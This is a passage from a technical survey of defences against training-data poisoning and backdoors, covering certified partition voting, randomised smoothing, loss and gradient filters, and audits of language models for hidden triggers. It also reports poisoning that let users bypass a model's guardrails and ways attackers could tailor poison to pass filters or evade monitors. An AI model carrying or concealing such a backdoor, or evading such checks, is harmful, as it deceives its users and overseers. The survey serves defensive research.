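1. Compute a hash of each training example and use it to assign the example to one of, say, 250 partitions. The hash depends on that example alone, so an added record can't move any other record to a different partition.
2. Train one model on each partition, with fixed random seeds so that the same data always produces the same model.
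3. Give each input the label that most of the models vote for.

A record that the attacker adds enters one partition and can change only one vote. Suppose 160 models classify a program as malicious and 90 as benign. Each model that switches reduces the lead of 70 by two, so 35 must switch to produce a tie at 125 votes each. In general, if the winning label has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the certificate is

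k = (n₁ − n₂)/2, rounded down

Levine and Feizi give ties to the class with the lower number. If the runner-up would win a tie, the developer subtracts 1 from the lead before halving it. The certificate in the example is therefore 34 if "benign" has the lower number, and 35 otherwise. Relabelling a record counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, and can affect two models, so a certificate of 34 covers only 17 relabelled records.

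The developer can calculate the certificate from data that is already poisoned. If the attacker added no more than 34 records, models trained without them would have given the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this protection extends to backdoors, provided the trigger doesn't fool models trained without the poison.

Levine and Feizi also developed a version for attackers who can change only labels. In this version, every model learns its features from all the inputs without their labels, and only the labels are divided among the models. The table gives each version's clean accuracy, followed by its median certificate. The median certificate is the largest attack under which at least half of the test images are guaranteed to be classified correctly.

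| Training data | Models | Any added or removed images | Label flips only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9%, 448 | 95.6%, 485 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4%, 509 | 93.9%, 645 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 50 | 70.2%, 9 | 90.9%, 25 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 250 | 55.7%, 5 | 90.3%, 124 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 1,000 | 44.5%, none | 89.0%, 392 |

The general version works well on digits, which a model can learn from very few examples. On CIFAR-10 it loses a lot of accuracy, because each of the 250 models trains on only 200 images and classifies just 35% of test images correctly on its own. The label-flip version keeps most of its accuracy but assumes the inputs can be trusted, so it suits a company worried about dishonest annotators better than one that accepts files from strangers. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic)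 Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the general version by using each example to train several models.

### Rare patterns in small partitions

Dividing the data also leaves each model with fewer examples of rare patterns. The clean malware data has 200 malicious records with P, so 250 partitions would get an average of 0.8 each, and about 45% would get none. The table gives the expected vote on a program whose only telling feature is P, assuming each model flags the program if its partition has more malicious than benign records with P and votes "benign" otherwise.

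| Models | Votes for "malicious" | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 | 22 added records |
| 100 | 84 | 33 |
| 250 | 134 | 8 |
| 500 | 162 | None, since the vote is "benign" |

No other number of models works noticeably better than 33. With 500 models, the vote misses the program even without an attack. A single detector trained on all the data withstands 190 added records, so partitioning provides a proof, but only for far fewer added records.

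A developer who knows that P matters can avoid this problem by putting trusted records with P into every partition. The proof still holds, because the attacker can't change those records. This doesn't help with a rare pattern that nobody has thought to include.

### Randomised smoothing

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, certify predictions against flipped labels without dividing the data. Imagine retraining a classifier a huge number of times, each time flipping every training label at random with probability *q*, and then taking the majority answer. If an attacker flips a few labels beforehand, the mix of noisy training sets changes only slightly, so a large majority will survive. When a share *p* of the classifiers agrees with the majority, the answer is safe against *r* flips:

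r = ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln(q/(1 − q))), rounded down

With q = 10%, 99% agreement among the classifiers is not enough to certify robustness to even one flipped label. Certifying robustness to six flips requires that no more than about one classifier in six billion disagree. More noise makes the requirement less strict, and at q = 40%, 99% agreement certifies robustness to 19 flips. But classifiers trained on such noisy labels are less likely to agree.

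Retraining a classifier billions of times to measure the probability of disagreement is infeasible, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use a linear classifier fitted by least squares. Its output for any input is a weighted sum of the training labels, which lets them calculate an upper limit on that probability directly, in about the time an ordinary prediction takes.

The method was tested on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. Without the defence, flipping 23 or fewer labels, chosen separately for each image, was enough to change the answer on more than 99% of test images. For 81.3% of test images, the smoothed classifier's answer was correct and certified not to change under up to 23 flips. On CIFAR-10 its median certificate was 175 flips, less than half of what Levine and Feizi achieved. The method also lowered accuracy on handwritten ones and sevens from 99.1% to 94.5%.

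Smoothing should preserve rare patterns better than partitioning, because each imagined classifier still trains on every record. With q = 10%, about 181 of the 210 records with P would still have the label "malicious", so the one-feature detector would almost never change its answer. The formula certifies the detector against about 25 flips, although an attacker would need 96 to change its answer.

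### Discarding examples that fit badly

Other methods limit the damage to a model's average error but offer no proof about any single prediction. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) introduced one of these, Trim, the loss-based filter for models that predict numbers. On house prices, the strongest attack multiplied the error of an undefended ridge regression by 60. With Trim, the error in most experiments was within 1% of a clean model's.

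A theorem also limits the error of a model trained on the best possible selection of examples under Trim. If the attacker adds poison equal to a share α of the clean data, the model's average squared error on at least 1 − α of the clean data is at most 1/(1 − α) times the clean model's error on all the clean data. For 1% poison, that limit is about 1% above the clean model's error. The theorem does not cover the other 1% of the clean data. In a data set the size of the malware example, that would be 1,000 records, and only 210 records contain P, so a model could be badly wrong on all 210 without violating the theorem.

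*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* tested how much Trim depends on the developer's estimate of the amount of poison. A low estimate left poison in the data, a high one removed useful clean examples, and both increased the model's error.

Sever, by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), looks for examples that pull the model in the same unusual direction. It trains the model normally, computes each example's gradient, and subtracts the average gradient. It then scores the examples with the spectral signatures method, using these gradients instead of representations. It removes the highest-scoring examples, retrains the model, and repeats the process.

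On the Enron spam data, a clean classifier had an error of 3%. With 1% poison, the worst-case error was 7.3% with Sever and 13.4% to 20.5% with the other defences. With 3% poison, Sever's error reached 13.5% after two rounds of removal. Some poisoned examples had gradients of zero because the model classified them as the attacker had labelled them, so Sever could detect them only after other examples had been removed. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4%.

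Trim and Sever can both remove the wrong examples when the attack targets a small group. Jagielski and colleagues show a case where Trim removes the group's real data as if it were the attack, which makes the damage worse. Sever would have a similar problem with P. In the poisoned one-feature detector, the correctly labelled malicious records with P have gradients about five times as large as those of the attacker's records, so they score about 26 times as high. If Sever scored each labelled class separately, as Diakonikolas and colleagues did, records with P would stand out in both classes. Sever would probably delete nearly all of them, leaving the detector almost no examples of P to learn from.

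The central difficulty with limiting the influence of small groups is that a training algorithm may not be able to distinguish a few poisoned examples from a few examples of a rare, genuine attack pattern. A method that ignores small groups will ignore both, unless the developer has some other reason to trust the genuine examples.

### Limits on any training method

Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that an attacker can defeat a learner once the attacker's share β of the training examples reaches ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the permitted error. Suppose two possible rules disagree only about a group that makes up a share ε of the data. Clean examples of that group make up (1 − β)ε of the training set and match the true rule. If the attacker's examples are the same inputs with the opposite label, the two sets of examples are equal in size when β = (1 − β)ε, or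 β = ε/(1 + ε), and the learner can't tell which rule is true. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* notes that a larger training set doesn't help.

For a rare pattern, ε is the pattern's own frequency. Malicious programs with P are 0.2% of the clean data, so about 200 contrary records are enough to make the data uninformative about them. The one-feature detector fails slightly sooner, after 190, because ten benign programs also contain P. Kearns and Li also observe that a learner can ignore very unlikely examples because they add little error.

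In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the best learner needs *n* clean examples to classify an input accurately, no defence can tolerate more than a constant times *N*/*n* poisoned examples on that input, where *N* is the size of the training set. They prove this for several simplified problems. In one, the labels of *m* different inputs are unrelated, so the learner has to memorise each one and needs on the order of *m* examples. Poisoning about 1/*m* of the training set is then enough to defeat any defence.

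P resembles that problem if nothing else identifies the malware. A malicious program with P appears about once in 500 records, so N/n is 100,000/500, or 200, as before.

If the conjecture is true, partitioning is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and the way to improve it is to use models that learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues did this by training on more varied alterations of each image. This change roughly doubled the certificates on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled them on traffic signs, at similar accuracy.

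*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture can overstate the threat to overall accuracy. The conjecture treats each input separately, as if the attacker could choose new poison for each one, but one set of poison may not work on many unrelated inputs. This objection hardly applies to P, because the same false records weaken the evidence against every program that contains P.

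### Looking inside the models

The standard certificate for partitioning assumes that one poisoned example can change any model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many label flips it would take to change each model's vote to each other class. They then find which vote changes would reverse the overall result with the fewest flips. On CIFAR-10, their method with 10 partitions certified up to 26.5% more flips at the median than the standard method with 1,000 partitions.

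Using fewer partitions also gives each model more evidence about rare patterns. With 10 models, each would train on about 20 malicious records with P and one benign one. The standard certificate for the one-feature detector would cover only four added records. But it takes 20 added records to change one model's vote, and the attacker must change five votes, so an exact calculation certifies 99.

So far, the exact calculation covers only flipped labels in infinitely wide neural networks, which behave like a simpler kind of model. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) handles ordinary networks and more general kinds of poisoning by bounding all the parameter values that training could reach. Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that related bounds can become too loose to be useful after a few training steps, especially with many classes.

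### Language models

Certifying generated text is harder, because changing one token can alter every token after it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) fine-tune several models separately and make them vote on each token before any of them generates the next. They distinguish a guarantee that the text won't change at all from a guarantee that the attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. The second is often more useful, since many changes in wording are harmless.

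In one experiment, researchers divided 50,000 examples of an agent choosing software tools among 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned each copy on its share. At the median, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent issue a different valid tool call. The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. Running the copies one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for one copy. Running them in parallel on enough processors could remove the delay, but not the extra computation.

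The table compares median certificates with the amounts of poison that worked against undefended models in experiments described earlier.

| Setting | Median certificate | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, added images | 9 | 25 images (Narcissus) |
| CIFAR-10, flipped labels | 392 | 1,000 labels (Jha and colleagues) |
| Language-model fine-tuning | 249 | 50 to 90 examples (Souly and colleagues) |

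The certificate exceeds the number of examples used in the attack only in fine-tuning, and that comparison involves different models and tasks. For malware, Yang and colleagues added 100 near-copies per target, which would far exceed the certificate of 34 in the voting example.

The guarantees were much smaller for preference data, which Ghitu and Wicker divided among only 20 models. With nine poisoned examples, they could certify that the first token wouldn't change to the harmful one for 26% to 55% of prompts, depending on the model. When they considered many prompts together, so that the attacker had to use the same nine examples against all of them, the figure rose to 93% to 99%.

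Voting also helped against attacks too large for any certificate to cover. When Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on a single model but at most 5.7% of the time on the 20 models voting together. If a backdoor needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned examples, partitioning may help because each model gets only a fraction of them. Partitioning would protect P less, because it also divides the genuine evidence. An attack designed for a voting system might also succeed more often. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) found that an attack designed for one network mostly failed against a partitioned system, and described attacks tailored to such systems as an open problem.

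The certificates for language models cover only the data that the developer divides among the copies. All 500 copies in the tool-calling experiment started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from pretraining could affect every vote. To certify a model against the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, a developer using the standard method would need more than 500 separately pretrained models, each trained on less than 0.2% of the text.

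## Auditing free-text data and finished language models

The developer of a malware detector can check a doubtful label by running the file in isolation to see whether it is benign. Documents in a language model's pretraining data have no such labels, and because many different words could reasonably follow any passage, an auditor has no correct answer to compare the text with. An attacker can also state a harmful association in ordinary prose. One article that calls a dangerous drug combination safe looks like an honest mistake, so the attack may be visible only in the number of articles that repeat the claim.

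Pretraining sets are also too large for people to read. A thousand people each reading 500 documents a day would need about 33 years to read six billion documents. Developers therefore filter the data automatically or examine the finished model instead.

### Filters at the scale of the web

Even a very accurate filter can let through enough poisoned documents to plant a backdoor. In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) start from the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker has to supply 250,000 for 250 to get through. Those 250,000 documents would make up only about 0.0003% of the 100 trillion training tokens they assume for a very large model.

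In this example, the filter forces the attacker to produce 1,000 times as much text, assuming it misses poisoned documents at random. But an attacker who knows how the filter works could write only documents that pass. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping the details of filters secret. They also suggest occasionally planting known malicious samples in the data to check that nobody has tampered with the filters.

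The calculation also assumes no false alarms. If the filter wrongly discarded 1% of clean text, the developer would lose a trillion tokens. Banerjee and Aarne note that many filters do well in experiments but become impractical at scale because they remove too much good data. Some subjects would probably lose more good data than others. For example, a filter for text about bypassing safety rules would also remove honest research on the subject.

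### Repetition and origin

The poisoned documents for a simple backdoor all contain the same trigger, so a developer can search for phrases that recur in otherwise unrelated documents. Removing exact duplicates of documents is not enough, because the text around the trigger may differ each time. A trigger that appears 250 times among six billion documents also doesn't stand out, because product codes, legal phrases and people's names recur just as often.

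Knowing where the documents came from can narrow the search. A phrase that first appears in the same week on dozens of unrelated sites is worth investigating. For such checks, Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording a web address and a time for every document, and the name of the model that generated any synthetic text.

Knowing where data came from is less useful for an audit when developers normally want data from that source. Public code repositories, for example, supply a great deal of legitimate code. Banerjee and Aarne describe a 2025 case in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in such repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on that text, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails.

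### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how improbable a text is, and flags text that scores too high. It is suited to detecting triggers made of odd strings, which can look unnatural in context, as *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) notes. It should also flag the gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

The filter has to score short passages, because a short trigger barely changes the perplexity of a long document. Suppose a document has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 3, which gives a perplexity of 20. Replacing five of them with random tokens that each have a loss of 12 raises the perplexity only to 21. In a 20-token passage with the same average loss, the same replacement would raise it from 20 to about 190. However, genuine passages with serial numbers, web addresses or rare names also score highly.

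Perplexity measures how unusual text is, not whether it is true or harmful. Fluent false claims about a medicine would pass a perplexity filter, and so would a trigger that is an ordinary topic or phrase.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also check whether each sample looks malicious, using its meaning as well as its wording. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) compared such a judge with a filter that flags words far more common in the suspect data than in a reference set. The basic version of the judge first looked for suspicious themes in 1,000 samples, then removed every sample that matched one. For the "oracle" version, the researchers gave the judge a description of the attack.

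The table gives the share of poisoned samples each method caught, followed by the share of clean samples it wrongly flagged.

| Fine-tuning data | Defender knows the attack? | Word-frequency filter | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean examples only | No | – / 3.6% | – / 7.8% |
| Examples with a planted nonsense word | No | 100% / 0% | 100% / 6.0% |
| Facts that lead a model to adopt Hitler's persona | Yes | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0.07% |
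| Innocuous-looking text about Israeli dishes | Yes | 0% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

The judge raised far fewer false alarms when it was told what to look for. Some of the samples counted in the 6.0% figure contained bad behaviour but not the trigger, so a developer might have wanted to remove them anyway.

The researchers' own attack, Phantom Transfer, was much harder to filter. None of the data-level defences they tested reliably stopped it, even when the defender knew exactly how it worked, and the two filters caught at most 6% of the poisoned samples. In most tests every sample was poisoned, and the attack's success depended on the share of samples poisoned rather than their number. The result is therefore more worrying for a company that fine-tunes on someone else's dataset than for one concerned about a few hundred poisoned web pages.

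Poisoning of data used after pretraining is a practical concern for AI agents. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security report (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can trigger remote code execution (an attacker running code on someone else's computer). A company that downloads a checkpoint often gets no training data with it, so it can audit only the model.

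### Questioning the model

The simplest way to audit a finished model is to ask it questions. Draganov and colleagues asked their poisoned models questions such as what their favourite thing was, and used another language model to judge whether something was wrong with the answers. The judge flagged models poisoned with the standard attack in 100% of evaluations, but it also flagged a clean model in 30%. The judge did substantially worse on models with a backdoor. Petri, an automated system in which one language model questions another over several turns, barely distinguished poisoned models from the clean one.

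### Reconstructing the trigger

An auditor could instead try to work out the trigger from the model. For an image classifier, this means taking each class in turn and searching for a small change that makes the model put almost any image in that class. The search is far larger for a language model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible triggers of five tokens, and the auditor doesn't know which output to look for.

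Microsoft researchers found a way to shorten the search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, noticed that models with a backdoor tend to memorise their poisoned training examples and can be made to repeat them. Their scanner needs the model's files, but no training data and no knowledge of the trigger. It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it chooses words.
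2. Group the outputs that share short runs of characters. In the largest group, keep the runs that appear in at least a third of the outputs, and join overlapping ones into longer strings.
3. Cut these strings into candidate triggers and put each one in front of a few ordinary questions. Score it by three signs: the model processes the candidate almost separately from the question, its output becomes less random, and its answer differs from the usual one. Keep the ten best candidates.
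4. Compare the model's answers with and without each candidate. Flag the model if a candidate makes its answers to different questions much more alike, or at least doubles the rate of security flaws in its code.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed sentence after a trigger, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that flags 20% of clean models would also flag none of 13 about 5% of the time. Most misses occurred because the trigger was lost in the second step or did not make the final ten. The scanner could often detect a backdoor without finding the exact trigger, because part of the trigger could be enough to set it off. In the smallest model, a single one of the trigger's five tokens did so about half the time.

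The last step depends on choosing a test that suits the backdoor's effect. Comparing answers for similarity works when the backdoor produces a fixed reply, and counting security flaws works when it produces insecure code. An auditor would need another test for a backdoor that, for example, made a model give subtly biased advice. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes varied outputs as harder to handle and recommends using the scanner as one part of a broader defence.

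Independent tests were less favourable. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) found that the released scanner detected two of four models with explicit triggers. In those two, the trigger appeared in more than half of the 510 outputs. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the scanner on a backdoor they had trained themselves. The scanner relies on the model having memorised its poisoned data, and they found only weak evidence that it had.

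Triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028, are difficult to reconstruct even for an auditor who already knows what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues reconstructed them in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Finding the affected task

Some poisoning has no trigger to reconstruct because the task itself sets off the behaviour. For example, a model might mention a particular country whenever someone asks for a short verse. Sun and colleagues ran Microsoft's scanner on 18 models poisoned this way. It flagged none of them, although it extracted fragments of the attacker's text from all 18.

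Localize-and-Detect compares a fine-tuned model with its base model. The auditor doesn't need the training data or either model's weights, but must be able to query both models and see the probabilities of at least the five most likely next tokens. The auditor also needs a list of candidate tasks that includes the affected one. The method's developers used 141 tasks with up to 30 prompts each.

In the first stage, the base model continues each prompt, and both models then predict every token of that continuation. The auditor measures how much their predictions differ:

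D = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m), with m = (p + q)/2

Here p and q are the two models' probabilities for each possible next token. D is 0 if the models agree completely and about 0.69 if their predictions don't overlap. The three tasks with the highest average D go on to the second stage.

Ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions, so in the second stage the auditor looks for the attacker's content. The base and fine-tuned models each generate 90 responses per task. The auditor searches for strings of up to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses but never appear in the base model's, and flags the fine-tuned model if any such string occurs in at least 60% of its responses.

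Sun and colleagues tested this on 108 versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones.

| Test | Affected task correctly reported | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 56 of 108 | 1 of 30 |
| Second stage applied to all 141 tasks | 16 of 108 | 21 of 30 |
| Differently worded prompts | 34 of 108 | – |
| Affected task missing from the list | 0 of 108 | – |

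The standard method found 45 of the 53 attacks that the researchers counted as successful. They counted an attack as successful if the attacker's content appeared in at least 60% of responses, which is also the detector's threshold, so the result is less impressive than it looks. The method found 11 of the 55 weaker attacks. A model that inserts the attacker's phrase into half of its answers could therefore pass, even though that might be enough for the attacker.

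The first stage prevents many false alarms. Fine-tuning gives clean models new verbal habits too, and one was flagged because it kept writing "make sure" when summarising dialogues. With 141 tasks to search, the second stage finds some such habit in most clean models. But the first stage can also miss the affected task among the ordinary changes. The method found 8 of 12 poisoned models when the clean data covered 20 tasks, but at most 2 when it covered 40 or 100.

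The method's accuracy depends most on the list of tasks. When the researchers removed the affected task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean and identified the wrong task in the other eight.

Banerjee and Aarne consider tests of a model's outputs alone inadequate for finding backdoors. Localize-and-Detect does better than their view suggests because it compares the model with a clean one and looks for behaviour that ordinary requests can reveal. Looking inside the models didn't improve its results. Output probabilities put the affected task in the top three for 73 models, while comparing the final layer's internal values did so for only 25.

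### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst and colleagues train a public model, which they assume to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's internal values on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the backdoor. The auditor then ranks new prompts by how much the two models differ on them. Prompts close to the trigger should also rank highly, so the auditor doesn't have to guess it exactly.

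The researchers scored the rankings on a scale where 1 means the most relevant prompts come first. For a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, the method scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor triggered by a fixed string, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The test somewhat favoured the method, because the researchers had made sure the prompts included a few groups close to the triggers. The method only ranks the prompts, so someone still has to read the top ones and decide whether the model's behaviour is suspicious.

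### When an audit finds nothing

A clean result rules out only the kinds of poisoning that the audit can detect. Suppose 10% of the models on a download site have a backdoor, and a scanner catches 36 of every 41 of them with no false alarms. A model that passes still has a 1.3% chance of having a backdoor. If the scanner can't detect half of the backdoors because of their type, the chance is 5.9%. If it can't detect any of them, the chance stays at 10% because the audit has provided no information. Nobody knows the real proportions, so an auditor can't turn a clean result into a reliable probability.

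Sampling the data has a similar limit. If 250 of six billion documents are poisoned, a random sample of a million has only about a 4% chance of including one. Attackers can also run published scanners themselves, so a clean result does less to rule out a careful attacker than a careless one.

Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend limiting the harm a model could do if an audit missed something. A company can log what the model does, restrict it to narrow tasks and run it in an isolated environment. It can also monitor the model's internal values during use, when any trigger would be in the input and the company wouldn't have to guess it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which simple classifiers trained on those values detected when a model was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Such classifiers may not work on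 other families of models, or on a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade them.
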